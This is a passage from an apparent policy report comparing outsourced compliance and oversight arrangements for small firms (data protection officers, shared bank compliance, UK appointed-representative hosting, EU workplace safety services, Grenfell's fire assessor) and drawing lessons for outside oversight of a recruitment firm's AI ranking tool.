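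The regulator had warned the Berlin company in 2021, according to the IAPP's *Berlin DPA imposes 525K euro fine over DPO violation* (2022). In setting the €525,000 fine, it considered the group's turnover of hundreds of millions of euros, the company's cooperation, and its correction of the problem during the proceedings (Lewis Silkin's *DPOs, conflicts of interest and a cautionary tale from Berlin* (2022)). The fine was not yet final when the regulator announced it. It made up almost three-quarters of the €716,575 in fines that the regulator issued in 2022, according to DataGuidance.

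The Berlin case is the closest of these to a consultant who sells a system and then reviews it. If the consultant's company hosts the ranking tool, that company is the recruitment firm's processor, and a consultant who also serves as the firm's data protection officer is checking a business they run. Common ownership made the Berlin arrangement convenient, but the conflict came from one person holding both jobs, so an independent vendor in both roles would have the same conflict.

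Fines on small companies have been much lower. Austria's regulator fined a Covid-testing laboratory with about 200 employees €5,000 for appointing its managing director as data protection officer (Mondaq, *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*). The laboratory had given him no set hours or separate budget for the role, and no reporting line to its supervisory board (Zunic Law, *CEO as Data Protection Officer?*). Poland's regulator fined a company called Specer, which had appointed its chairman, €2,700 (EDPB, *Polish SA*). In Estonia, a genetics company was fined €85,000 after a data breach, including €5,000 for the conflict of interest created by appointing a member of its management board (Mondaq, *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR*).

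Two larger companies with in-house officers paid more in 2025, for weaknesses in the officer's position within the organisation. Toyota Bank Polska had placed its officer under the director of IT security, and its €132,000 fine also covered a failure to document profiling. The telecoms company Telenor paid around €350,000 over its officer's set-up and independence and its lack of internal controls (Mondaq's *Norwegian decision sends message to companies*).

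None of these penalties involved an independent contractor. Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest, since a contractor is rarely the client's chairman, or regulators may mostly catch conflicts they can prove from an organisation chart. In the EDPB's *Appendix 1.2* (2024), a collection of national reports, the French regulator says that proving an officer has too few resources takes a thorough analysis. It also finds it hard to choose which organisations to investigate unless a current or former officer complains. A contractor who is short of time because they took on too many clients has little reason to complain.

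These fines also fall on the client. Article 38 makes the organisation responsible for giving its officer enough resources and preventing conflicts, so a contractor who takes on a hundred clients risks losing contracts or being sued by clients, but not being fined under these articles. By contrast, David Osunkwo, the outside compliance chief behind the $182 million filing, received a personal penalty and a suspension under US securities law.

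### The 2023 survey of officers

Twenty-five regulators, most of them using questionnaires, examined the position of data protection officers in 2023. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers, and 17,490 replied. On average across the participating regulators, about 70% of officers were on their organisation's staff, and roughly a third served a group of companies or several public bodies.

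The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called the survey results "encouraging" in its summary, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most respondents said officers had the means to do their job and organisations generally followed their advice. But 15,108 of the replies came from organisations and 2,382 from officers, and the two groups gave different accounts.

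| Answer given | Average among organisations | Average among officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's tasks are clearly set out in writing | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation always involves the officer in data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |

Part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators surveyed only one of the two groups. But organisations gave the more positive answer on all four questions, and they had a reason to, since the regulator asking could fine them. The EDPB noted that answers about compliance were more positive in countries where regulators ran formal investigations than in those that used large anonymous surveys.

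Some respondents nonetheless admitted breaking the law. In the median country, about 14% said the officer received instructions on how to do the job. About a third had the officer draft or carry out impact assessments, which are the organisation's responsibility. An outside officer who writes the recruitment firm's assessment of its ranking tool will have to judge their own work. A firm without a specialist will be tempted to ask the officer to write it. On average, 17% did not expect the officer to report to top management.

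Officers in the private sector seemed better resourced than those in public bodies. In the surveys by the four regulators that covered only private organisations, 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% for the six that covered only public bodies. These figures are weak evidence about firms of 30 people, because the questionnaire had no question about the organisation's size. The surveys may also have undercounted shared officers, who could have replied once for all their clients.

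### Officers with too many clients

Several regulators told the European Data Protection Board that outside officers were taking on more clients than they could serve properly. The Hungarian regulator had found officers appointed by more than 100 organisations and thought they most probably could not do the job properly. At 1,800 working hours a year, an officer with 100 clients has 18 hours for each, or an hour and a half a month. An outside compliance chief for investment advisers who has 14 clients and works the same hours has about seven times as long for each.

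It is easier to justify giving one officer many clients when the clients are alike and the officer can reuse the same advice. Københavns Kommune, the City of Copenhagen, reported that in 2024 its data protection office served as officer for 146 self-governing institutions, all of which have operating agreements with the city. Even so, one person working full-time would have only 12 hours a year for each institution, so visits would be short and rare.

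The minutes from Aabenraa Kommune give an example of a contract. The municipality's outside officer offered a hotline for four hours a month and help with impact assessments for six hours a quarter, a total of 72 hours a year for a municipality with many separate services.

Internal data protection officers can also have little time for the role. In a survey by Croatia's regulator, about half of officers said they could spend two working days a month or less on it. More than 80% had another main job, and 29% of respondents reported that the officer had no expert knowledge and held the post because the law required one. For many organisations, then, the realistic alternative to a part-time outside specialist is an employee who has equally little time and knows less about the law.

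There is little evidence comparing officers on staff with outside contractors. The EDPB survey asked whether officers were staff members, but its main report does not compare their results with those of contractors. In its investigations of 15 organisations, the French regulator noticed that shared officers were more often short of time. That fits the concerns about outside officers, but the sample is small, and a shared officer can be an employee, as at X-FAB, where several sister companies shared one.

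Denmark's regulator went furthest in scrutinizing outsourcing. It had noticed law firms serving as data protection officer for several municipalities while also advising them and handling their legal cases. After the 2023 survey, it opened an investigation into whether municipalities that outsource the role have the structures to keep their officers independent and able to do the job. Its earlier inquiries into officers' resources at a couple of municipalities, begun in 2019, had found no breach.

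The EDPB recommended that organisations check how many clients an outside data protection officer has, but it set no maximum. Victoria Olson DeLucia, the outside compliance officer, gives investment advisers similar advice.

### Borrowing the model for AI

Since the AI Act creates no such post, a small firm that wants these safeguards for an outside AI officer must put them in the contract. The firm can promise not to instruct the officer on findings, guarantee access to logs and recruiters, and agree to a long notice period. It can also require the officer to disclose how many other clients they have. The French regulator publishes a template engagement letter for data protection officers that would be a reasonable starting point. But the firm and the officer can change their contract at any time, and no regulator will fine the firm for breaking it.

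Many small firms will probably give the AI work to their existing data protection officer. This could create a new conflict, because the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have authority over its use, while the GDPR keeps the officer independent by keeping them out of decisions about data. An officer can advise on the ranking tool without a conflict, but one who chooses the tool or decides which applicant data to feed it has determined the methods of processing and, under the X-FAB test, should not also review them. A firm that wants an outsider with the power to stop the tool may therefore need a second person.

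Auditing processing that is already under way is the weakest part of the officer's existing role and the part that matters most for AI. The French regulator found that organisations usually focus on involving the officer when they design new processing, and very rarely set out how the officer can audit existing processing. In Hungary, most officers had carried out no internal audit since their appointment, or had not documented one. An officer who works this way would review the ranking tool when the firm buys it and might never look at it again, however often the vendor changed the model.

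## Compliance functions shared between small financial firms

Small financial firms can also share compliance work. In the United States, small banks may pool staff as equals to guard against money laundering. In the United Kingdom, a small firm can trade under the authorisation of a larger firm, which must supervise it. Under this form of hosting, the larger firm is liable for the small firm's mistakes, whereas an outside data protection officer is not liable for the firms they serve.

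### Pooling among US community banks

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires even the smallest bank to have internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named officer in charge. In October 2018, four agencies that supervise banks or credit unions joined FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, in issuing a statement on how banks could share this work (Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA, OCC and FinCEN, 2018). They thought sharing was generally most suitable for banks with a community focus, simpler operations and a lower risk of money laundering.

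Banks may share controls, testing and training. An employee of one bank can help another draft policies or adjust the system that flags unusual transactions. The same employee could instead test the other bank's programme, except for any part they had worked on. Several banks can also hire one instructor to train their staff.

The agencies were much more doubtful about sharing the named officer, and concluded that it might not be appropriate. A bank may not reveal that it has reported a customer's transactions as suspicious, and an officer serving four banks would know about the reports at all four. The officer also has to follow each bank's daily work and keep its board informed. The SEC, by contrast, lets one person serve as compliance chief at 14 investment advisers. The agencies also advised banks to agree in writing on who does what and how they will protect confidential information.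 Each bank remains responsible for its own compliance even when someone else does the work.

Peer testing is cheap, but two banks that test each other may be lenient, because each knows that a harsh report could bring one in return. Three banks could avoid a direct exchange of favours if A tested B, B tested C and C tested A.

There appear to be no published figures on how many banks or credit unions (lenders owned by their customers) have pooled staff since 2018, or on whether examiners found fewer faults at those that did. Credit unions seem well suited to pooling, since many already own service companies jointly. Few institutions may have seen much to gain, because the agencies discouraged them from sharing the officer, who is probably the programme's largest expense at a small bank.

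Recruitment firms that pooled applicants' records to check a ranking tool for bias would have a similar confidentiality problem, because each would give personal data to a service that also worked for its competitors.

### Trading under another firm's authorisation

A firm that carries on regulated financial business in the UK normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Since 1986, the law has exempted "appointed representatives" from this requirement. These firms trade under the responsibility of an authorised firm, called their principal. According to HM Treasury's consultation paper *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2026), the two firms must have a contract, and the principal must accept responsibility in writing for the business they have agreed on. The principal is then liable for what the representative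 does in that business "to the same extent as if he had expressly permitted it".

Representatives mostly advise on financial products or arrange them, but are not allowed to manage investments. They include mortgage brokers, financial advisers, and shops that offer credit at the till. More than a third are "introducers", which may only pass customers to the principal and distribute certain advertising. There were 33,311 representatives and 2,380 principals at the end of September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *AR numbers fall despite generating £13bn in regulated revenue* (2026).

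According to the FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime through greater use of data* (2023), about half of principals have one representative, while 4% have more than 50. Principals appoint 88% of representatives mainly to distribute products. Another 7% join for hosting, compliance services or help in starting up. The principals of this 7% include "regulatory hosts", which do little or no regulated business and make their money by supervising other firms. A regulatory host is the closest equivalent to a company that sells outside oversight to small firms.

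### The case for hosting

Hosting lets very small firms enter the market. More than half of representatives earn less than £100,000 a year from regulated business, so a full-time compliance specialist's salary could use up most of that income. A start-up can also try out a service under a host's supervision before applying for its own authorisation. HM Treasury credits the regime with promoting competition and innovation and wants to keep the current range of activities open to representatives.

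The principal also has a reason to check. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles customers' disputes with financial firms. When it upholds a complaint about business the principal has accepted, it directs the principal to put things right, so a customer of a two-person brokerage has a claim against a larger firm.

A principal has much more authority than an adviser. It can end the appointment, after which the small firm must stop its regulated business unless it finds another principal or obtains authorisation. The FCA can also concentrate on about 2,400 principals instead of directly supervising more than 33,000 small firms.

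Some hosts also provide a lot of supervision. In data that the FCA collected in 2021, over 70% of principals offering hosting reported having at least one full-time employee directly overseeing representatives for every five representatives they had. If that employee works 1,800 hours a year, each firm gets 360 hours, nearly three times what an outside compliance chief with 14 clients can give. The hosts supplied the staffing figures themselves, and those figures do not measure the quality of supervision.

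### What a host earns and spends

A host usually charges each firm a fee and pays for supervising it. Suppose, with invented prices, that a host charges 20 firms £18,000 each a year, or £360,000 in total, and pays £70,000 for each member of its oversight staff. It also pays the FCA £250 a year for each full representative, or £5,000 in total. That rate was set in 2021, though Financial Planning Today's *Number of appointed reps continues to fall* reported a later proposal for a variable fee.

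| Firms per overseer | Oversight staff | Staff cost | Left for other costs and profit | Hours per firm each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | £280,000 | £75,000 | 360 |
| 10 | 2 | £140,000 | £215,000 | 180 |
| 20 | 1 | £70,000 | £285,000 | 90 |

A host that cuts its oversight staff from four to two saves £140,000 a year. If poor supervision can lead to a £400,000 compensation bill, the cut still saves money on average unless it raises the annual chance of such a bill by more than 35 percentage points. For a £4 million bill, the threshold is 3.5 points. But a host cannot pay more than it owns, so very large losses deter a thinly capitalised host less than they should. When a firm fails, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may compensate its customers with money from the rest of the industry.

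Insurance can fill part of the gap, and an insurer that charged understaffed hosts more would give them a reason to hire. Most principals in the FCA's 2021 data had adequate cover where the rules required it. A minority had only partial cover or relied on their representatives' policies, and the FCA found some policies that did not cover representatives.

The host with four overseers also loses £17,750 a year for each bad firm it expels, unless it can cut staff as well. Expelling four would use up £71,000 of its £75,000 surplus. The FCA identified this conflict of interest in its consultation paper *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021), warning that principals relying on income from their representatives may be less willing to supervise them properly or act quickly against them. This is a form of consultant capture, and it arises even though the host is legally liable for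 the outcome. A host that depends on one large representative has an even stronger reason to keep it.

### Complaints and supervisory cases

According to the FCA's 2021 figures, principals generated on average 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases (problems that the regulator's staff take up with a firm) than other authorised firms. Regulatory hosts averaged 14.3 supervisory cases each, compared with 4.3 for principals, and the hosts' cases tended to be more severe. The FCA attributed most of the problems at hosts to too few resources for oversight, inexperience in the markets where their representatives worked, and weak controls.

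Counting cases by firm exaggerates the difference between principals and single firms. A principal with ten representatives is responsible for 11 businesses, so it would normally have more cases than a single firm even if all 11 were well run. But the FCA's *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022) reports that principals also had more complaints and supervisory cases per pound of revenue in every market it examined, so size does not fully explain the difference.

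The FCA's figures link hosting representatives to more complaints, but they do not show how many of the extra complaints hosting caused. At that time, principals reported complaints about themselves and their representatives as a single total. Firms that choose to become representatives may also be newer or weaker than firms that obtain their own authorisation, in which case they might have done as badly, or worse, under direct supervision.

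Principals and representatives also accounted for 61% of the £1.1 billion in claims on the compensation scheme between 2018 and mid-2019, but the FCA did not compare that figure with their share of the market.

### Documented failures

In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA gave the results of 13 enforcement cases, closed between 2019 and 2021, about firms' oversight of their representatives. In the only case that led to a sanction, the FCA censured the firm, which had to pay £400,000 in compensation, but did not fine it because it was in serious financial hardship. Eight cases ended without action because the misconduct was not serious enough, and four ended in other ways, such as intervention by supervisors. Principals have less to fear from careless oversight if they expect few sanctions, and no fine if they run out of money.

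The FCA described a case in 2023 in which a principal took on an introducer shortly after one of the introducer's directors had been imprisoned for fraud. The FCA found that the principal had poor checks on new representatives and too few staff for its many introducers. After a review, the principal dropped most of them and then ceased trading. Even a good initial check can go out of date, yet 38% of principals in the FCA's 2021 sample looked for criminal records only when they appointed a representative.

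The best-known case is Greensill Capital Securities, a representative of Mirabella Advisers and part of a finance group that collapsed in 2021. The FCA estimated that the whole group's failure directly cost investors about £1 billion, but it did not attribute that loss to a lapse by Mirabella. The collapse raised the question of how closely a principal must watch a representative's unregulated business, for which the principal may have accepted no responsibility.

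### The 2022 rules

The FCA tightened its rules from 8 December 2022. Principals must now give 30 days' notice before they appoint a representative, and report each one's complaints and revenue every year. They must also review each representative's business annually, including, for full representatives, its finances and the fitness of its senior managers. The principal's board must approve a yearly assessment of how well the principal meets its own obligations.

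Regulatory hosts must notify the FCA before they start hosting, but they face no special limits. In 2021 the FCA raised the possibility of banning hosting, limiting the number of firms per host, or requiring a minimum ratio of oversight staff to representatives, but the 2022 rules included none of these. A minimum ratio would have directly reduced hosts' incentive to save money on supervision.

Between July 2022 and August 2023, principals ended their relationships with more than 1,300 representatives after FCA supervisors intervened with individual firms. Principals can therefore expel representatives, but in these cases they did so only under pressure from the regulator. In an earlier, small pilot of closer scrutiny for new principals, 65% either withdrew their applications or were likely to be refused.

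Principals' oversight seems to have improved since then, though unevenly. The FCA later surveyed 251 principals by telephone and examined documents from 23. It concluded that oversight was improving but there was "more to do", according to FX News Group's *FCA says there's "more to do" in oversight of Appointed Representatives*. Healey (2024) called the findings mixed in *Principals and their Appointed Representatives*. Complaints are a more direct test of whether customers benefited. Health & Protection reported that principals' complaints record improved relative to other firms in two of the three main groups the FCA tracked. The FCA had no comparable group of principals outside the new rules, so the improvement may have other causes.

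Between late 2021 and September 2026, the number of principals fell by about a third from about 3,600, and the number of representatives fell by about a sixth from about 40,000. The FCA had expected its rules to drive out around 10% of principals. It is unclear how many of the principals that left were poor supervisors and how many were sound firms that found the rules too expensive. The average principal now supervises 14 representatives, up from 11.

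### The government's reforms

Any authorised firm can still appoint representatives without the FCA's specific approval. HM Treasury regards this as a gap, because a firm may run its own business well but be unable to supervise someone else's. It announced reforms in August 2025 and consulted on the details between February and April 2026. The reforms require changes to the Financial Services and Markets Act.

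Under the proposals, a firm would need the FCA's permission to act as a principal. Existing principals would receive it automatically, which would avoid disruption but also let those that supervise poorly continue without a new check. The FCA could later restrict or withdraw the permission without acting against the firm's whole authorisation.

Customers would also gain protection where a principal is not responsible for what its representative did. The ombudsman currently has to reject these complaints, but would be able to consider them against the representative directly. HM Treasury acknowledges that many representatives are small and might not be able to pay a large award. Cases where the principal is not responsible are rare, but customers are unlikely to know in advance which business the principal has accepted responsibility for.

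The government would also bring representatives under the same conduct regime as authorised firms. Many of their staff would no longer need individual FCA approval, because principals would check their fitness instead. The FCA could create a senior post at each principal, so that a named person would be accountable for overseeing representatives.

### Liability, expulsion and access

| | Pooling among US banks | Hosting in the UK |
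|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Each bank, for its own compliance | The principal, for the business it has accepted |
| Who can expel a member | The other banks can end the sharing agreement, but the member can stay in business | The principal can end the appointment, and the member must then find another principal, obtain authorisation or stop regulated business |
| What the sharer can see | Whatever the agreement and confidentiality rules allow | The regulated business, if the principal looks closely enough, but not always the rest of the firm |

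A pooled employee at a US bank who finds a serious fault can report it, but the bank's own managers have to fix it. A host has much more authority because it can demand changes and enforce them, but it is less independent because it loses income when it expels a firm. Pooled staff have less to lose financially if their employer shares costs without making a profit, though they may still hesitate to criticise a neighbouring bank.

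A recruitment firm could use a contract to copy only part of the hosting arrangement, because AI deployers cannot transfer their legal duties. A trade association or franchise group might agree to supervise its members' ranking tools, reserve the right to make members stop using them, and pay part of members' losses if its supervision failed. But the recruitment firm could leave the group and keep using the tool.

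A host firm, as principal, also has less access to its representatives' business than its legal responsibility suggests. Representatives earned about £13.1 billion from regulated financial services in 2025 and £24.5 billion from unregulated ones, according to the FCA's *Appointed representatives data*. Problems may therefore start in business that the principal has no duty to supervise closely. In April 2026 the FCA also found that some representatives with no reported regulated activity were active, and that their principals had misclassified or misreported the business (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA sets out good and poor practice in relation to managing potential*, 2026).

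## Outside safety services for small employers

European employers have had to arrange expert help with workplace safety for more than thirty years under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989), which covers public and private employers of every size. Many small employers buy this help from outside. They keep all their legal duties when they do, whereas a UK host takes over some of its representatives' duties.

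Under Article 7 of the directive, an employer must first designate one or more of its own workers to handle protection and prevention. These workers need the right abilities and means, and the employer must give them adequate time and may not put them at a disadvantage for doing the job. If nobody at the firm is competent enough, the employer must enlist a competent outside service or person and tell them about any known or suspected hazards. Governments define the abilities that designated workers and outside services or people need. They may also let competent employers at some kinds of firm do the job themselves.

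Article 5 keeps the employer responsible even after it hires an outside service. Article 11 requires the employer to consult workers or their representatives before hiring one, and lets them appeal to the safety authority if they think the arrangements are inadequate. Job applicants have no comparable say in whom a recruitment firm hires to oversee the tool that ranks them.

### Commission v Netherlands

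From 1994, Dutch law let employers choose their own expert workers, outside experts, or a mixture, but most chose outside experts. According to *Advocate-General finds Dutch health and safety legislation breaches EU law* (2003), by Eurofound, the EU's research agency on working conditions, employers had to use a certified service for some tasks, including risk assessment, and few companies could meet the certification standards in-house.

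The European Commission sued, arguing that Article 7 gave employers no such choice. The Dutch government replied that outside services met strict quality standards and were often more objective. The Commission answered that workers know the risks better, have more reason to care about their own and their colleagues' safety, and can speak for those colleagues. It also cited research finding that outside experts did not necessarily make workplaces safer. In one case it cited, a company provided a risk assessment over the internet without visiting the firm.

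In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (May 2003), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands, holding that Article 7 of the directive lets an employer use outsiders only where it lacks competent staff. The judges relied on the directive's wording and its aim of involving workers in their own safety. They did not consider accident figures for the two arrangements, so the judgment is weak evidence that insiders do the job better. A 30-person firm with no competent employee must still hire someone, as it did before the ruling.

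The judges assumed that outside services were "without doubt" protected if clients ended their contracts suddenly, but cited no rule to support this. The directive bars employers from putting designated workers at a disadvantage, but doesn't extend that protection to outside services. EU privacy law, by contrast, protects both in-house and external data protection officers.

### What the Netherlands changed

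The lower house of the Dutch parliament approved a new system for occupational health services in December 2004. Eurofound's *Occupational health services to be reformed* (2005) describes a new legal provision that required employers to use one or more of their own employees for general prevention work. Employers with fewer than 15 employees could do this work themselves. Firms that had "insufficient opportunity" to organise the work internally could still bring in outsiders.

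A certified expert normally tested a firm's risk assessment. Among firms that used a scheme designed for their industry, those with fewer than 25 employees could have a lighter test, and those with fewer than 10 needed none. These rules made compliance cheaper, but they removed the outside check from the firms least likely to employ a specialist.

The law also left each firm to decide from its own risk assessment how much expertise it needed. This is somewhat circular, because a firm that overlooks a hazard will also overlook the need for someone who understands it. The certified expert might notice the gap, but the employer could depart from the expert's advice if the workers' representatives agreed. Dutch unions worried that workers might accept inadequate arrangements, though the labour inspectorate could still step in.

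Dutch employers must designate a prevention officer and hold a basic contract with a safety service or company doctor. A recruitment firm could voluntarily adopt a similar arrangement for the AI tool it uses to rank candidates. One recruiter would get protected time to watch how colleagues use the tool, and an outside specialist would test the recruiter's findings. This would combine the specialist's knowledge of what to look for with the recruiter's observations between visits.

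### Who buys outside help

*First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), reports that 62% of EU workplaces with at least five employees used an outside provider for safety tasks in 2024, the same share as in 2019. Between May and October 2024, interviewers questioned the person who knew most about safety at each of 41,458 workplaces of this size in 30 countries.

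Larger workplaces were more likely to use an outside safety service. The directive's logic suggests the opposite, since small firms are the least likely to have a competent person on staff. Detailed figures from the previous survey, of 45,420 workplaces, show a similar gap. *Third European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER 2019)* (Howard, Antczak and Albertsen, 2022) reports that about three-quarters of workplaces with 50 or more employees got safety information from contracted experts. The average for all workplaces was 64%, so the share among smaller ones must have been below that. Only 26% of workplaces with five to nine employees used an ergonomics expert, in-house or external, and 12% used a psychologist.

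Most customers seem satisfied. In 2019, 86% of workplaces that had used outside services rated them very good or quite good. The share answering "very good" ranged from 22% in the Netherlands to 74% in Croatia. These ratings don't show that the services made anyone safer, because an employer who wanted a cheap document for the inspector could be satisfied with a service that provided one. The survey also relied on one person at each workplace, who may have chosen the provider.

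Howard and colleagues found some signs that assessments were more thorough when employees took part. When employees did the assessment, alone or jointly with an outsider, it was more likely to cover people who worked at the site but were not on its payroll than when an outsider did most of the work. Employees were also more likely to help design the resulting safety measures when internal staff did the assessment. These are correlations, and they may arise because employers who care about safety are more inclined to involve their staff.

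### Paper compliance in small firms

Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues studied 162 small firms in nine EU countries for a separate EU-OSHA project, reported in *Safety and health in micro and small enterprises in the EU*. The firms ranged from farms and construction companies to shops and care homes. The researchers visited each firm, watched people work, and interviewed the owner-manager and a worker, for a total of 362 interviews.

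Many firms had produced a written risk assessment only to satisfy the law and rarely used it. The smaller the firm, the less formal and systematic its safety work tended to be. People often thought of the most common risks as part of the job. They noticed obvious physical dangers more readily than stress or illnesses that take years to develop, and bias in a ranking tool is similarly hard to notice.

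Where the law made firms hire outside safety services and owners saw the regulator as more punitive than supportive, owners tended to view the service as the minimum necessary for compliance. They commonly regarded safety as the service's responsibility and had little to do with it themselves. Walters and colleagues wrote that these owners had in effect "contracted this responsibility out". Compliance often went no further than completing paperwork, which some services helped to produce.

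Other services gave much more extensive support and improved safety beyond the legal minimum, mostly when the owner-manager took an interest and became involved. An outside AI officer's success may likewise depend on whether the founder attends the meetings and acts on what the officer finds. A good officer could encourage the founder's interest, but the study does not show how often outsiders got indifferent owners involved.

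The 162 firms were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what proportion of small firms comply only on paper. Well-established firms with stable, permanent workforces were overrepresented, and firms that compete by holding down wages and working conditions are harder to recruit for such research. Compliance among small firms is therefore probably worse than the study found.

Pressure from larger organisations had mixed effects. Some parent companies gave small subsidiaries a safety system, supplied expertise and inspected the results, an arrangement that resembles a shared compliance function with authority behind it. Others refused to let managers spend money on safety. Some large customers required their suppliers to meet safety standards, while others demanded deadlines that made safe work harder.

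### Competing on price

Outside safety services increasingly have to survive as ordinary businesses. Walters, Johnstone and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research and consulted about 30 specialists for *Prevention services for occupational safety and health in the European Union*. They report that governments and unions have long been withdrawing from funding these services. After Sweden deregulated its services in 1992 and Denmark did so in 2002, provision shrank and the services gave less advice on prevention.

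The review found some evidence that providers increasingly sell minimum contracts, especially to small firms that want to meet what they believe the law requires. Competition on price can lower the quality of the service, weaken its independence and change what it does. For example, Dutch and other providers have taken on more work managing sick leave, which saves employers money but does not necessarily prevent illness.

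Many Dutch firms bought the service only because they had to. In a survey of 1,000 companies by the providers' trade association, reported by Eurofound in 2003, at most 30% of small and medium-sized firms would have signed a contract voluntarily. A provider whose customers mostly don't want its product has good reason to make it cheap and undemanding. If small firms come to see AI oversight as just a compulsory purchase, the market for fractional officers could also come to favor cheap, undemanding service.

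More secure funding seems to help. In Germany and Austria, compulsory accident insurance supports prevention services, and the review cites some evidence that these services reach small firms that are otherwise hard to serve. Small firms in the same area or industry have also shared services, but these have been difficult to fund. The review found many good examples of help for small firms, but little evidence that anyone had made such help systematic or could sustain it on a large scale.

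### Inspectors rarely check

Someone other than the client should also check the outsider's work, but government safety inspectors visit small workplaces relatively rarely. Across the EU, the share of workplaces that had a visit in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024. In 2019 it was 66% for workplaces with at least 250 employees and 37% for those with five to nine. If visits happened at random and at a constant rate, 37% would mean one visit about every six and a half years. Only 21% of professional, scientific and technical businesses had received a visit, which would mean one about every thirteen years.

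Inspectorates now use data to send inspectors where the risks seem highest. *How labour inspectorates and prevention services contribute to occupational safety and health* (Haysey, Battaglini and Zagdan, 2026) compared Germany, Ireland, Norway, Poland and Portugal and analysed 31 case studies. It concluded that none of the five inspectorates had enough staff for comprehensive coverage, and recommended partnerships, digital tools and more training inside firms. EU-OSHA's final report on its small-firm project also called for stronger state inspection in every member country.

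### Sweden's regional safety representatives

Under Sweden's Work Environment Act, a union can appoint a regional safety representative to cover small workplaces that have no safety committee. The representative works for the union, so an employer that dislikes the findings has no contract with the representative to end. A state grant has long covered part of the cost.

The representative has powers that few paid consultants have, including a right to enter the workplace and see safety documents. The representative can also ask the employer to correct a fault and, if the employer refuses, take the matter to the Swedish Work Environment Authority, which decides whether to order the change. If work poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health, the representative may stop it until the authority rules, and is not liable for any resulting losses.

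The system's main gap is that it excludes small firms with no union members, because the union needs at least one member at the workplace. In 2020 the Swedish parliament rejected a government proposal to extend access to workplaces that had a collective agreement but no members. A regional representative also covers many workplaces and cannot know each one as well as an employee does. The union may have its own interests, such as recruiting members, but these give it no reason to overlook hazards.

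Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of these visits on injuries. The EU-OSHA surveys offer only indirect evidence, because their questions cover safety representatives in general, most of whom are employees. In the 2019 data, workplaces with a representative had 203% higher "chances" of regularly assessing their risks. "Chances" must mean odds here, because a probability of 60%, for example, could not triple. Tripling the odds would raise it to about 82%. The association is strong, but it is again only a correlation.

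Swedish employers rely less on outsiders for risk assessment than employers in some other countries. The first column below comes from the 2024 survey and the others from 2019.

| Country | Internal staff mainly carry out risk assessments | Uses information from contracted experts | Uses information from the labour inspectorate | Uses information from trade unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 84% | 59% | 72% | 62% |
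| Denmark | 80% | 47% | 60% | 41% |
| Spain | 6% | 84% | 29% | 17% |
| Slovenia | 7% | 90% | 49% | 17% |

Spain and Slovenia nonetheless had some of the highest shares of workplaces that regularly carried out risk assessments, at 95% and 92%. Compulsory outside services may be good at getting assessments done, but EU-OSHA acknowledges that the survey did not measure their quality.

No regulator or union has a similar right to enter a recruitment firm on behalf of the applicants its ranking tool rejects. A professional body or applicants' group could employ a visiting reviewer, but firms would have to agree to the visits, and those that most needed one would probably refuse.

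### The fire risk assessor at Grenfell Tower

The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, documented what can happen when a client trusts an outside expert without checking him. The tower's manager, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation, was not a small firm, since it ran thousands of homes for the borough council. The fire had many causes, and the inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised the makers of the cladding and insulation, the companies that refurbished the tower, and successive governments.

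The organisation that managed Grenfell Tower used one self-employed assessor for its whole estate. He had gradually taken on the role without a formal selection process. The inquiry found that he had misrepresented his experience and qualifications, inventing some of the qualifications, and that he was not qualified to assess a building as large and complex as the tower. The organisation relied on him uncritically, although a few calls to the bodies named on his CV might have exposed the false claims.

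His assessments had serious shortcomings. He often failed to check whether the organisation had dealt with the risks he had identified earlier. The organisation had no adequate system for making sure that it dealt with these risks, and it built up a large backlog of safety work. The council was supposed to oversee the organisation but gave its fire safety work too little scrutiny. A better-qualified assessor would not have been enough to prevent the failure, because the organisation would have added his warnings to the same backlog.

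A competent assessor might not have identified the danger of the cladding. Before the Fire Safety Act 2021, it was unclear whether a fire risk assessment for a block of flats had to cover the outside walls. An AI officer's contract can have a similar gap. If the firm asks only for a review of its policies, even an excellent officer may never test the ranking tool.

Parliament responded to the wider failures with the Building Safety Act 2022, which includes a provision against appointing a fire risk assessor who is not competent. The inquiry went further and recommended compulsory accreditation, with an independent body certifying each assessor's competence. The government accepted this in February 2025.

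### Registers and competence rules

The UK had already tried a register of qualified general safety consultants. It was set up after critics called for controls on the growing number of unqualified businesses that small firms hired to write their risk assessments and safety policies. In their 2022 review, Walters and colleagues judged it unclear how far the register had helped small firms get suitable advice. It can only help owners who know it exists and choose to use it.

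A compulsory register would work better against invented qualifications if the body running it checks those qualifications and removes people who fall short. It would save small clients from having to judge expertise they lack. The register should also specify the kind of work each person can do. Someone competent to assess a corner shop may not be competent to assess a tower block, and a lawyer who can explain the AI Act may not be able to test a ranking tool for bias.

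Competence rules also have drawbacks. The high Dutch standards pushed work out of firms and towards certified services, even though employees knew the workplace better. Many EU countries are short of qualified safety specialists, so a strict requirement could raise prices or leave small firms waiting. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring less training for routine monitoring than for the technical review of a high-risk tool.

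Accreditation does little to change how much of a consultant's time the client buys or what the client does with the advice. An accredited consultant on a minimum contract may still never visit, and an owner may still file the report unread. A register could partly address this by setting standards for the work as well as the consultant. It could require consultants to visit the site, talk to workers and check on earlier recommendations, and its staff could inspect a sample of completed assessments.

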